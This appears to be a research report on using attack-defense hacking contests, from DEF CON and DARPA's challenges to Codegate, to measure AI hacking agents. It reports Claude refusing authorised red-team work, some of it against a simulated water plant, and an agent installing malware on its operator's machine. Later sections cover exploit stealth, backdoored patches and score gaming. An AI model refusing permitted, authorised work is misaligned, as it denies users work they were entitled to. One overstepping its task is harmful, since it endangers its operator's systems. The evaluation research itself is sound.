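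At the Western regional, one copy of Swarnam began refusing every red team task. It worked again in a new session, so the refusals are weak evidence about the model's abilities. Qweary had also worried that refusals would become more common over a long day, because Claude might lose the text explaining its authorisation when it condensed its memory. If this happened in a trial, there would be fewer break-ins in the afternoon, and the students' defense would appear to have improved.

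Anthropic's account controls could have had an even larger effect. On the night after the first day of the final, the company flagged Qweary's account for a possible violation of its terms of service. Qweary filled out a form and had approval by morning, but a slower review could have left Qweary without Swarnam for the second day.

Refusals were particularly common when the target was simulated industrial equipment. The final included a model water treatment plant, and Claude repeatedly refused when several groups of red teamers asked it to attack such systems. Some of Qweary's agents refused and others did not, and Qweary still got into the plant's systems, copied the control database and wrote Swarnam's name into a controller's memory.

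Claude can help with this kind of attack when it has permission. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory using Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. A refusal at the final therefore wasn't evidence that the model lacked the skill, and a student team's plant may have survived because the model refused rather than because the team defended it well.

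Suppose researchers tell an agent to attack ten machines in a trial. It refuses to attack four and breaks into three of the other six. Its success rate is 30% of all the machines, or 50% of those it tried. The 30% figure is closer to what an ordinary customer could do with the model. Neither figure shows what someone could do after removing the model's safeguards, because the four machines it refused to attack might have been easier or harder than the rest. To measure that, researchers would have to arrange access without those refusals before the trial. They should also report any attack that a person finished by hand after a refusal, so that the agent isn't credited with work it refused to do.

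The agents also made mistakes unrelated to refusals. At the final, one of Borges's agents started installing malware on his own computer to find out what the malware did. Borges, who was watching, called it "absolutely the worst idea I have ever heard". An unattended agent could disable its own equipment this way, and the students would appear to have stopped it. It could also spread malware to a machine outside the competition network, so the organisers should run the agent on an isolated computer that they can wipe and replace.

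## The DEF CON CTF finals: flags, service checks and patches

DEF CON is a hackers' convention in Las Vegas that draws nearly 30,000 people a year, and its CTF dates back to 1996. Teams qualify in an online jeopardy round in May, then spend three days in August attacking one another's programs. Software counts the break-ins at the finals, whereas in a collegiate competition a break-in counts only after an attacker has reported it and an official has accepted the report. The finals leave a much more precise record of who broke into what than any collegiate event does, though the break-ins are of an unusual kind.

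### One tick

As in any attack-defense CTF, every finalist runs its own copy of the same flawed services. One service in 2025 was Jukebooox, a simulated jukebox to which players could upload songs. A malicious song could take control of the simulated devices listening to it, according to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), an account by a member of the team that came eighth.

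At the start of each tick, the game software places a new flag in every team's copy of every service. In contests that score availability, it also runs service checks. Teams then run exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in, against the other teams' copies. A successful exploit reads the victim's flag, and the attackers send it to a submission server. A team earns nothing for submitting its own flag. In an earlier DEF CON final that roptimus (2014) analysed, stolen flags also expired if teams didn't submit them in time. The software tallies the points at the end of the tick.

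Teams automate most of this. SRLabs' team had a script that attacked every rival in every tick and submitted the flags it captured, so its members could look for the next flaw while the last exploit kept earning points. Order of the Overflow's *DEFCON CTF finals 2021 (whole game)* (2021), a statistical summary by the group that ran the finals from 2018 to 2021, reports 18,570 stolen flags in 328 ticks. The network was scheduled to be open for 24 hours over three days, so ticks averaged a little over four minutes.

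Those 18,570 thefts came from far fewer separate exploits. An exploit that works on all 15 rivals captures 15 flags a tick, or 600 in about three hours. The organisers evidently saw this as a problem, because in 2020 they retired a service as soon as one team had stolen 600 flags from it. A trial that added up an AI agent's flags would mostly measure how long the defenders took to repair the first flaw it found. The time of the first theft from each team and the number of different flaws the agent used would be better evidence of its skill.

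### Uploading a patch

A team that finds a flaw will want to fix it in its own copy. In 2018 the organisers took control of all the machines that ran the services, so teams had to submit their patches for approval. Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era* explains that the organisers tested each patch and installed it only if the service still worked. If an installed patch failed a later test, they put the old version back.

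For most services, the organizers severely limited which files a team could change and by how many bytes. They wanted to prevent "superman defenses", all-purpose protections that block attacks even if the team hasn't found the flaw. Such a protection would be useful to a company, but in a contest it would let a team with good general software beat a team that understood the program.

Patches often failed. In 2021 teams attempted 510 patches and the organisers deployed 274, so 46% never went live. Some may have failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the repair, since the organisers offered to help teams whose patches failed a test for such a reason.

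Central testing would have stopped most of the fake services that collegiate teams have used to fool the scoring software. It isn't foolproof, so in 2021 the organisers also inspected installed patches by hand. They threatened to disqualify any team whose patch passed the tests but deliberately brought down its service. In a trial, the approval system would also record the exact time of every repair, which researchers can otherwise only estimate from a student's incident report. But defenders would no longer have to decide whether a hasty repair was safe to install, which is one of the harder decisions in a real incident.

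The rules on what rivals can see have varied. In 2025 every team's patches were public, according to SRLabs. Rivals could copy a patch, or compare it with the original program to find the vulnerability. Some teams therefore hid backdoors in their own patches and attacked anyone who installed them.

### The 2021 scoring rules

Order of the Overflow's *dc ctf 2021 finals* (2021) gives that year's scoring rules in full. Teams could earn three kinds of points in each tick.

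| Points | How a team earned them | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 for each flag stolen from another team, or 0.5 if the thief used a stealth port | 35% |
| Defense | 1 for each service on which attackers exploited some other team but not this one | 35% |
| King of the Hill | 10, 6, 3, 2 or 1 for the top five places, with no reduction for ties | 30% |

A stealth port is a second entrance to a service that hides the attack from the victim's traffic recordings. King of the Hill is a separate kind of challenge in which teams compete for the best solution to a task. SRLabs gives the example of writing the shortest attack code that can read a flag, with more characters forbidden each round.

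The organisers scaled each category against the team that did best in it. Out of 100, a team's score was therefore:

35 × (its attack points ÷ the highest attack total) + 35 × (its defense points ÷ the highest defense total) + 30 × (its King of the Hill points ÷ the highest King of the Hill total)

There were no points for uptime, because the organisers didn't install patches that failed their tests.

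The defense points are harder to interpret than the attack points, which are fairly clear. A team earned a defense point if attackers exploited another team's copy of a service but not its own, even if nobody had tried to attack its copy. A high defense score could therefore mean that a team had good patches or that its rivals were attacking other teams.

King of the Hill can also change the ranking while providing little information about attack or defense. In 2018, attack counted for 40% of the score, defense for 40% and King of the Hill for 20%. Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018) gives the results by category, out of 1,000 points.

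| Team | Attack | Defense | King of the Hill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFKOR00T | 400 | 377 | 164 | 940 |
| PPP | 314 | 400 | 200 | 914 |
| Sauercloud | 175 | 332 | 166 | 672 |
| mhackeroni | 182 | 351 | 14 | 547 |

Mhackeroni scored slightly higher than Sauercloud on both attack and defense, but finished 125 points behind because it scored lower in King of the Hill. PPP had the best defense and King of the Hill scores, but DEFKOR00T stole enough flags to win. Researchers testing an attacker could use only the attack scores, which isn't possible when a collegiate competition gives a single total.

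### A worked tick

Suppose four teams each run one copy of the same service. In this tick, Team A uses an exploit to steal one flag from Team B and one from Team C. It hasn't attacked Team D yet, but in the same tick Team D submits a patch that stops its own copy from working.

Under the 2021 rules, Team A gets two attack points. It also gets a defense point, because the service was exploited elsewhere and nobody broke into its own copy. Teams B and C get nothing. The organisers reject Team D's patch and leave its vulnerable copy running. Team D still gets a defense point, because Team A hasn't attacked it.

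If the contest ended there, with no King of the Hill challenge, Team A would have all 70 possible points, 35 for the highest total in each of the two categories. Team D would be second with 35, even though its only action was to write a patch that didn't work. The other two teams would have none.

Other organisers penalise a broken service more heavily. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, describes attack-defense scoring in general as depending on the number of flags stolen and whether a team's service is live. Suppose an organiser lets teams install their own patches, and awards 1 point for stealing a flag, deducts 1 for losing one and awards 2 for passing the service check. If Team D's bad patch takes its service down, the team misses those 2 points.

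| Team | Flags stolen | Flags lost | Service check | 2021 rules, out of 70 | Rule with uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | Pass | 70 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | Pass | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | Pass | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | Fail if the patch goes live | 35 | 0 |

Team D falls from second to last. Under this rule, a team would rather lose a flag than switch off the service, and companies usually have the same preference about their online shops. If the service check were worth only half a point, Team D would finish on 0 and Teams B and C on −0.5, so switching off the service would be the better choice. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse a sensible defender's decision, which will also change how many flags an attacker captures.

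Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Final Scores* (2014) describes another scoring scheme, which the group used when it ran the finals. Each team's copy of a service began with 417 flags, which moved between teams during the game. In principle this makes the contest zero-sum, meaning that one team can gain only what another loses. The earlier final that roptimus analysed was not quite zero-sum, because some flags became inaccessible to every team.

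Ordinary software errors can also make automatic scoring go wrong. On the first day of the 2018 final, the organisers found an error in how their software calculated scores. They had a correct record of what each team had done, so they recalculated everything. The top six teams kept their places, but some of the others moved. In *DC 28 CTF Postmortem*, which covers the 2020 event, Order of the Overflow admits that virtually all its mistakes as organiser affect the outcome in some way. Researchers should keep the raw record of thefts and repairs separate from the points, so that they can correct a scoring mistake without rerunning the trial.

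### When to attack and when to wait

Exploits reach their targets over the network, so the victim can record them in packet captures. Order of the Overflow (2020) describes how competitors traditionally searched these captures for attacks and patched the flaws behind them. They could also replay the recorded attacks against the other teams.

SRLabs' team captured a rival's exploit for the first stage of Jukebooox and replayed it, as many other teams did. The intended solution required knowing how to encode data in sound, and nobody on the team knew enough about this to write an exploit quickly.

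The second stage was harder to copy. The team found a memory error in the program but couldn't trigger it until they used an audio file from another team's attack. This gave them a working exploit, but they learned only after the contest why the file worked. Certain sounds can make a hard drive protect itself by stopping writes, and the simulated laptop failed after 16 such errors.

An AI agent could collect flags in the same way. It might be good at copying attacks but bad at finding flaws, and a flag count would not show the difference. Human teams could also copy the agent's exploit and get credit for its discovery. The organisers' software already records which team first exploited each service, and a trial should report those first exploits separately from later ones.

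Organisers have tried to make copying exploits less attractive. In 2018 they released traffic for a service only after several teams had exploited it heavily or play had settled down, and they told players to spend less time "ripping exploits off the wire". From 2020 they offered stealth ports instead. Under the 2021 rules, the victim got no recording of traffic sent through its stealth port, but an attacker who used that port at all during a tick earned only half a point for the victim's flag in that tick.

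Suppose an exploit works on all 15 rivals, who repair the flaw ten ticks after they first see the attack. An open attack earns 15 points a tick, or 150 in total. A stealthy attack earns 7.5 points a tick, so it has to last more than 20 ticks to earn more. If hiding the traffic keeps the exploit working for 30 ticks, the stealthy attack earns 225 points. Its actual advantage would probably be larger, because rivals who see an exploit can copy it, and every flag they steal with it narrows the inventor's lead.

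A team could also save its exploit for the end of the contest, when its rivals have little time to respond. Suppose a team with 100 ticks left waits for 90 of them. It would earn 150 points in the last ten ticks if nobody else had found the flaw. But if there is a 2% chance in each tick that another team finds it and prompts everyone to patch, the chance that it is still secret after 90 ticks is 0.98^90, or about 16%. If discovery makes the exploit useless, waiting earns only about 24 points on average. Holding back therefore makes sense mainly when the flaw is very hard to find or the end is near. Under the 2021 rules, the team also risked the organisers retiring the service first.

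A team normally wants to patch its own copy of a service before it attacks, because a rival could capture the exploit and send it back. When patches are public, however, the patch can reveal the flaw before the team has stolen any flags. If the team attacks first, it can steal flags for at least one tick, but it stays vulnerable until its patch passes the tests, which the 2021 figures suggest could easily take more than one attempt.

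A spy with a secret exploit faces some of the same choices, since any use might reveal it. But a spy usually wants to read one organisation's email for months, and gets no reward for stealing from 15 organisations every four minutes. An agent that attacks every other team at once at DEF CON is responding sensibly to the scoring. Researchers couldn't conclude from this that it would be equally noisy in a company's network, or that it could avoid detection if it tried.

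### The 2026 finals

The Benevolent Bureau of Birds took over the contest in 2026 for a four-year term, according to UBC Computer Science's *UBC competitive hacking team to organize this year's top-tier cybersecurity competition* (2026). The group consists of more than 30 students and alumni from the University of British Columbia and Carnegie Mellon University, and had won the previous four finals as players.

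The May qualifier drew 686 teams, and 12 of them reached the final. The Korean news agency Newspim (2026) reports that this was the first season with settled rules on AI. The organisers restricted and penalised teams' use of AI alone to solve challenges in the qualifier, but put no limits on AI in the final.

CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), by a member of a Brazilian team that came 28th, gives an idea of what the qualifier allowed. The team declared its policy as "HumanLedAi", which meant that AI could help as long as people led the work. One challenge consisted of photographs of paper strips printed with pieces of network traffic, supposedly carried by pigeons. The players needed an administrator's login cookie, but the strip with the cookie was missing. A former student realised that they could narrow down the missing characters with a checksum, a number computed from the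 whole message, but this failed at first because the team had the wrong time in the message. Another member asked an AI agent to work out the time from other parts of the traffic, and the team then found the cookie.

The agent supplied the step that made the solution work, but "human-led" still seems a fair description because people transcribed the strips and had the main idea. In another challenge, the players ran out of good ideas and handed the remaining search to agents, which also failed. The same label covered both, and it would probably cover a team whose agents did nine-tenths of the work under loose supervision. To find out what the AI had contributed, an organiser would need the teams' logs as well as their declarations.

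The lack of restrictions makes the final even harder to interpret. Blue Water won with 578,103 points, 27% more than the runner-up, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the team. AI may have contributed to the win, since Blue Water had used it successfully the year before. At the 2025 final, a Blue Water player competed in LiveCTF, a side tournament of one-on-one puzzle matches, with an AI agent running in the background. The agent solved three challenges by itself during the team's five matches. In one match, the player kept working for a while on a challenge that the agent had already solved.

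But Blue Water was also a combination of six hacking teams and had come second three years in a row. Georgia Tech doesn't mention how it or its rivals used AI in 2026, and any of the 12 finalists might have had agents writing exploits and patches all weekend. A researcher who entered an AI attacker in this final might therefore be testing it against defenders who also had AI help, so they couldn't treat the other teams as a human baseline.

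Organisers can measure an agent more cleanly by running it themselves. Shellphish and the ACTION Institute did this in their March 2026 student contest, where teams uploaded agents that had to solve some challenges on their own. The contest began as an attack-defense event but has used the jeopardy format since 2023, so the agents had no live opponents.

Debono, whose company sponsors CTFs, doubts that moving from jeopardy to attack-defense play will protect competitions from AI. He argues that the quality of a team's exploits and patches often matters less than its preparation, such as tools that disguise its own attacks or automatically copy other teams' attacks, and he expects AI to make this worse. DEF CON finalists partly agree about the importance of preparation, although a player quoted by Georgia Tech likes that the format rewards good tools. Debono's objection is serious for a trial,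 but organizers could manage it by starting every team, including the AI's, with the same tools for copying and disguising traffic. Preparation would then explain less of the result.

### Getting points back for a stolen flag

In 2026, a team that lost a flag could recover some of the points by finding that flag in its recorded network traffic and submitting it. Georgia Tech calls this the "rebate mechanic", and it may be the year's most useful new feature.

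It is a simpler version of the collegiate incident report, without the executive summary. A flag is either correct or incorrect, so software can check it immediately, and writing quality doesn't affect the score. The rebate also rewards defenders for investigating a theft afterward, which the 2021 rules did only indirectly.

In a trial, the time between the theft and the rebate claim would roughly measure how quickly the defenders traced the attack. It wouldn't necessarily measure human attention, because teams can automate parts of the process. A Blue Water member built and maintained a service to handle rebates, and SRLabs' team used traffic software that automatically labelled any connection in which one of its flags had left the network. The software can do this because the defenders know exactly which string to look for. An attacker can respond by scrambling the flag before sending it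 out, and real stolen data, such as a customer database, doesn't usually contain such an easily recognized string.

### Compared with an attack on a company

The finals provide proof of a break-in within minutes. They also last for enough ticks, or scoring rounds, to show an agent losing access when a defender patches the flaw and regaining it if the agent finds another.

The targets, though, have little in common with an office network. The organisers write most of the services for the event and build the flaws into them. SRLabs describes the finals as heavily focused on reverse engineering, and the 2026 challenges included a made-up computer architecture and a programming language of bird emojis. One of the more conventional tasks was defending Netscape Navigator, a browser from 1994. An agent that did well would show that it can find and exploit flaws in unfamiliar programs, which is a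 rare and dangerous skill, but not that it can do what collegiate red teams mostly do, such as trying default passwords, moving from one machine to the next and hiding among ordinary administration tools.

Attackers don't have to look for their targets either. In 2021 every service had a known address that differed between teams only by team number. Each team also had its own copy of the program, so it could test an exploit in private until it worked and then use it on all its rivals. Someone attacking a company may be able to buy a copy of its email software, but won't have a copy of its whole network and settings.

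The services have no ordinary users, only organisers' tests that stand in for customers, so attackers have no employees to deceive and no desktop passwords to steal. Nearly all the traffic comes from the organisers or from rivals, so defenders don't have to work out whether an odd connection is an intruder or an employee. That probably makes attacks easier to spot than they would be in a company. The lack of users also removes much of the harm a mistaken response could do. Seoul Shinmun's *SK쉴더스 EQST, 글로벌 AI 보안 역량 입증…데프콘34 AI CTF서 글로벌 5위* (2026), a report on one of the Korean finalists, says that teams still had to keep their services working while they responded to attacks. But a failed check only loses points, whereas a mistaken response in a company can lock employees out of systems they need.

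The defenders are also unusual. SRLabs' team had 30 or more players, some in a hotel suite and others connecting from elsewhere. They were all there to hack and had no policies to write or customers to answer. A player who has just written an exploit also knows exactly which line of the program to repair, so attacking makes the team better at defending, an advantage few companies have. An agent that failed against such a team might still get past an ordinary IT department.

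Finally, teams can keep working overnight while the contest is paused. In 2025 the attack-defense network was open for 16 hours over three days, and the two nights in between gave teams another 34 hours to study the programs and prepare exploits and patches without being attacked. An AI agent that needed a day or more to find a flaw could do most of its work in those hours, with no defender to interrupt it. In an attack on a company, it would have to spend at least some of that time on a network where somebody might notice it.

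## Autonomous entrants against human teams: Mayhem in 2016 and Codegate in 2026

In August 2016, a computer system called Mayhem competed against human teams in the DEF CON final and finished last of 15 entrants. It had earned its invitation the day before the final by winning the Cyber Grand Challenge, an all-machine contest run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military.

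Mayhem had no language model, so its 2016 placing can't show what AI agents could do in 2026. The two events are still useful to anyone planning a trial, because the machines' results depended heavily on the scoring formula and on the software that connected the machines to the contest.

### A final with no people in it

The Cyber Grand Challenge final took place on 4 August in a Las Vegas hotel ballroom. Seven systems, each on its own rack of computers, played an attack-defense CTF against one another. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, they played 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, or just under six minutes per round.

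Nobody could help the machines once play began. Mayhem stopped submitting anything partway through, and the organisers refused its team's request for a reboot, according to David Brumley's IEEE Spectrum article *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*. Brumley's company, ForAllSecure, built Mayhem.

Each machine received programs it had never seen, without their source code. Mayhem looked for flaws by running fuzzing and symbolic execution at the same time and passing useful inputs from one to the other. Fuzzing feeds a program many random variations of an input and notes which ones crash it or make it do something new. Symbolic execution turns the program's logic into equations and solves them. If a program runs its flawed code only when x + 5 = 7, a fuzzer has to reach 2 by chance, while symbolic execution can solve for it directly. But a large program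 branches so often that the equations become unmanageable, and fuzzing works better there.

A machine proved a flaw by uploading an exploit, which the organisers' software ran against a chosen rival. The exploit had to either crash the rival's program in a precisely controlled way, which represented taking over a computer, or read four bytes from a secret area of memory, which represented stealing data. Software could check either result without a human judge, as with DEF CON's flags.

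The programs ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system that DARPA created for the contest. It had seven basic commands and no stored files. Team Shellphish, whose machine came third, wrote in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that many of its members thought this simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible at the time. Doing well on DECREE therefore did not show that a machine could attack an ordinary Windows or Linux computer.

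### Availability, security and evaluation

DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gives the basic formula for one service:

score = availability × security × evaluation

*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), written by the designers of the scoring, defines the three terms as they applied in each round of the final.

| Term | Range | How a machine earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | The lower of two marks, one for passing tests of the service's functions and one for not using extra time, memory or disk space |
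| Security | 1 or 2 | 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round, otherwise 1 |
| Evaluation | 1 to 2 | 1, plus the fraction of the six rivals that the machine exploited through the same service |

The organisers multiplied the result by 100. A machine that kept a service running perfectly, protected it from all six rivals and exploited each of them scored 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 400 points. The rule on patching turned out to matter a great deal. In the round when a machine installed a patch, its availability for that service fell to 0, and rivals could download the patch and study it.

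Suppose rivals exploit a service in every round, and the machine has no exploit of its own. If it leaves the flaw unpatched, it scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 100 = 100 points a round. If it installs a patch that stops the attacks but slows the service enough to cut its availability to 0.4, it scores 0.4 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 80 points a round. The machine therefore scores lower with the slow patch, even without counting the round lost to installing it.

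The table gives totals for ten rounds, including the lost one.

| Choice | Rivals exploit the flaw every round | No rival finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the flaw alone | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Install a perfect patch | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Install the slow patch | 720 | 720 |

If opponents attack a flaw constantly over ten rounds, patching it is worthwhile only if the patch keeps availability above about 0.56. If nobody attacks the flaw, even a perfect patch loses 200 points. A company might also tolerate a small risk to keep its online shop fast, but not if somebody were copying its customer database every six minutes. The contest, however, halved the score for the theft of four bytes and for a complete takeover alike.

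The teams had to make these choices without knowing the exact penalty for a slow patch. DARPA kept that part of the formula secret to discourage gaming, though teams knew that the first 5% of extra running time or memory carried no penalty. Team Shellphish found its measurements so unreliable that it gave up testing patches for speed during the final. Price and colleagues later acknowledged that the secrecy had led some competitors to model the penalty incorrectly.

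### Third place for doing nothing

fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, used DARPA's round-by-round data to calculate what a machine would have scored if it had never patched or attacked anything. The answer was 258,500 points. Only Mayhem, with 270,042, and a system called Xandra, with 262,036, did better, so an idle machine could have taken third place and $750,000.

The calculation probably overstates slightly how well the idle machine would have done. Some exploits may have failed because every rival had already patched the flaw, and they would have worked against a machine that patched nothing. But the main reason for the result is that most patches made a program unavailable for a round without preventing an attack. Price and colleagues report that the machines exploited only 20 of the 82 sets of programs used in the final. Mayhem had software that decided when a patch was worth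 the lost availability, and it sometimes waited.

Mayhem itself was idle for much of the final. Brumley says it crashed after round 40, while fuzyll says it did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. The round scores fit Brumley's version slightly better. Mayhem was about 11,900 points ahead of the imaginary idle machine after 40 rounds and about 11,500 ahead after all 96, so it won the contest on its first 40 rounds.

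The ranking did not reliably show which machine attacked best. Team Shellphish says its machine, Mechanical Phish, launched more successful exploits than any other and had fewer of its own services exploited. It came third because of its strategy, which included patching decisions that lost it points. The ranking was even less reliable because the scoring terms were multiplied, so a machine could exploit all six rivals through a service and still score nothing if its own copy was down.

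The rules also encouraged attacks that were unlikely to work. A machine could launch each exploit up to ten times a round against each rival, with no penalty for failures. Some machines launched such attacks whenever they lacked a working one, including random guesses at the secret memory, one of which was correct. This traffic could also hide real attacks.

As a defense, one team added a fake flaw to most of its patched programs. The flaw looked easy to exploit in common analysis tools, but an attacker couldn't reach it on the contest's hardware. Several rival machines wasted attacks on it. The same trick would be worth trying on modern agents.

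### Mayhem against 14 human teams

The DEF CON final started the day after the machines' contest and ran for about 48 hours. Its organisers changed the whole competition so that Mayhem could take part. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) explains that every team had to work with DECREE programs and upload its exploits and patches to the scoring system, as in DARPA's contest. The human teams got a more convenient interface with the same functions. They also had some warning because DECREE puzzles had appeared in the 2015 qualifier.

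Mayhem had already competed in this format, which was new to most of the human players, and that should have helped it. But the programs were much harder than those in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. The captain of PPP, the winning team, recalled a dozen or fewer very difficult programs, whereas most of those in DARPA's contest were easy or of medium difficulty. Before play began, DARPA (2016) quoted Mike Walker, who ran that contest, as saying, "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

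Mayhem finished 15th of 15 with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368 and PPP had 113,555. Legitimate Business Syndicate says Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game, but Mayhem's captain, Alex Rebert, remembers it never ranking higher than second or third from last.

Mayhem finished only 1,321 points behind the 14th-placed team, but the difference in skill may have been larger than that gap suggests. Under DARPA's formula, a working service earned at least 100 points a round even if its owner did nothing. If the DEF CON organisers used the formula unchanged, this minimum made up a large part of every team's total, so the teams differed more in skill than their totals suggest.

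Mayhem, too, had some human help. The organisers relaxed the rules to let people work on its team, and Rebert spent much of one night repairing it.

### Ability or interface?

Rebert had to repair how Mayhem read the traffic recordings. In DARPA's contest, each recording was labelled with its sender and receiver. At DEF CON the labels were reversed, so an attack by PPP on Mayhem appeared to be an attack by Mayhem on PPP. The human teams noticed and swapped them back, but Mayhem couldn't, so it had more difficulty copying its rivals' attacks. After the repair, Mayhem found a few more crashes.

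In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a podcast produced by ForAllSecure, Vamosi explains the mistake. DARPA was so worried about leaking details of its contest software that the DEF CON organisers had to write their own version, which was supposed to work with the same machines. The organisers had no real chance to test it with Mayhem.

The organisers made another mistake that affected every team. They had told some teams that the scoring system would rerun each exploit in later rounds, but it didn't. Afterwards they reran the game with the error corrected and published new scores. This could restore missing points but couldn't change what the teams had done. Attackers may have wasted hours replacing exploits that seemed to have stopped working, and defenders might have patched their programs if the same attack had hit them every round.

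There is good evidence that Mayhem had real ability. Security Boulevard's *Case Study* (2016), a technical account by Mayhem's makers, describes a DEF CON program that kept a file system in memory. The program's author had hidden a difficult memory leak in it and didn't expect Mayhem to find it. Mayhem instead found an unintended flaw that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place, and used it to take full control of the program.

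Several people on PPP had seen the same flaw and thought it would be very annoying to exploit. One of them, George Hotz, who had unlocked the iPhone as a teenager, was still working on it when Mayhem's exploit hit his team. This story also comes from ForAllSecure's podcast, but the people telling it played against Mayhem, and it doesn't depend on the score.

Rebert's team thought the interface's flipped labels mattered, and 1,321 points is a small enough gap that this fault could easily have cost Mayhem a place or two. The fault is much less likely to account for the 41,508 points between Mayhem and PPP, especially since Mayhem stayed last after the repair. The programs were harder than those Mayhem had been built for, and the best people were clearly better at them. But Mayhem's exact place is almost worthless as a measurement. Ned, who worked on both Mayhem and PPP, says on the podcast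 that he still doesn't know how Mayhem would have done under equal conditions.

Swarnam's trouble with its logging proxy in 2026 was also a fault in the connection, so better models haven't removed the problem. Besides testing the proxy, trial organisers could rehearse on a practice network with a known flaw and a recorded attack. They could check that the agent can read the recording, submit an exploit and get credit for it. If the agent fails at a task it can do elsewhere, the fault is probably in the connection.

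The defenders' knowledge of the machine also affected the match. PPP's captain had spent two years working on the Cyber Grand Challenge and knew exactly how Mayhem worked. He was confident that Mayhem's patches contained no hidden backdoors, so his team copied them. Other teams also copied them, so Mayhem's good defensive work helped its opponents. People who have built or studied an AI attacker shouldn't defend against it in a trial, unless the trial is meant to test informed defenders.

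One other team brought its machine from DARPA's contest and used it alongside people. That team finished tenth, and the official scoreboard lists Shellphish in tenth place. Rebert doubts that anyone can tell from such a result whether the people or the machine deserve the credit, and the same doubt applies to the results of the AI-assisted red teamers of 2026.

### The AI Cyber Challenge and its planted flaws

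DARPA's next competition of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, held its final in 2025. It again had seven finalists with automatic systems, but this time the systems used large language models and worked on open-source software, with the aim of finding and patching its flaws (DARPA, 2025). The official scoring guide covers proofs that a flaw is real, patches, and standard-format reports of suspected flaws, and it sets budgets for the teams' use of language models (AIxCC, 2025).

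DARPA therefore still required each system to prove that a flaw existed and repair it, but removed the rivals that attacked the system's services. Without them, systems no longer had to choose between patching immediately and waiting, and their repairs had to be good but didn't have to withstand an opponent trying to bypass them.

The change made the results easier to interpret, because the organisers had planted 63 flaws and could work out what share the systems found. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports, from DARPA's figures, that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 and patched 43, in more than 54 million lines of code. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152 in computing, and the systems took about 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

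In the 2016 final, by contrast, a machine lost points for a flaw only if a rival exploited it. The designers knew of attacks on every program and had used them to test patches in the qualifier, but not in the final. Price and colleagues think that using them in the final too might have made patching more worthwhile.

The 2025 figures don't show whether any of these systems could beat a defender. Even an excellent system that needs 45 minutes to find and repair a flaw in source code could struggle in a live network, where an attacker usually has no source code for much of the software and the defender may remove the flaw in the meantime. The figures also combine the results of all seven finalists, so they don't show how many of the 54 flaws any one system found.

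A known list of flaws would, however, improve the kind of undefended first run that *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* uses as a baseline. If the agent finds only one flaw in ten in that run, the defenders in the live event may have very little to do. The agent in the live event would have to start afresh, with no notes from the first run.

### An 18th place at Codegate

Codegate is an international hacking competition in Seoul. More than 3,300 people from 88 countries entered in 2026, and the finals took place on 23 and 24 July. An "AI Hacker" developed by the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and the Codegate Security Forum competed there as a special guest (The Korea Times, 2026). It placed 18th in the open division, according to a Korean news report from the closing day (유, 2026).

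It isn't clear how good 18th place is, because the number of teams in the final doesn't seem to be easily available. As a special guest, the AI presumably didn't have to qualify. The human finalists had qualified through an earlier round, so even a low place among them might be better than most of the 3,300 entrants could have managed.

The format is uncertain too. The Korea Times says the winning team, BunkyoWesterns from Japan, worked through cryptographic puzzles and system vulnerabilities, which sounds like a jeopardy contest. But it also says the AI looked for flaws and patches at the same time, which sounds more like attack-defense. If it was a jeopardy contest, nobody was defending against the AI, so its ranking is not direct evidence of how it would perform against a blue team.

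The Korea Times calls the agent autonomous, in an article published with the help of generative AI. That word could describe anything from an agent that ran untouched for two days to one that its developers restarted whenever it got stuck. Mayhem, which its makers also called autonomous, needed a night of repairs.

유 mentions a view that AI still falls short of people's strategy and judgement on complex problems. No detailed explanation from the organisers has turned up to support it. The AI may have failed at the hardest challenges, run out of time or computing budget, or had trouble with the contest's software, and each would support a different conclusion.

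The Codegate entrant's place can't be compared with Mayhem's to measure progress either. Mayhem attacked and patched small programs for a special operating system, the 2025 systems repaired open-source code with no opponents, and the Codegate entrant did the same tasks as Codegate's finalists. Their results (last of 15, 86% of planted flaws and 18th place) therefore don't form a trend. Also in 2026, the company Veria Labs had several AI models race to solve each challenge of the BSidesSF CTF, a jeopardy contest. Shapira reports that it came first of 688 teams by solving all 52 challenges, although 15 other teams also got the maximum score. BSidesSF had probably become too easy to separate the best entrants, though Codegate evidently had not.

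At least some of the human teams at Codegate must have used AI themselves, because a subheading in 유's report attributes victory to combining several AI models. The AI Hacker may have finished behind them because they had human judgement, or because they had more and better models.

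## AI agents on both sides of 23 attack-defense matches

The machines in DARPA's 2016 contest attacked and defended without language models. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller contest that used language models. AI agents did all the attacking and defending in 23 matches, and the researchers wanted to know whether the agents were better at attacking or defending.

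The matches took place on Battlegrounds, a service from the hacking-practice company Hack The Box. Each team got a copy of the same flawed Linux machine and had 15 minutes to defend it while attacking the other team's copy. Both teams used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model and CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source system for running hacking agents. Each team ran two agents at once, one attacking and one defending.

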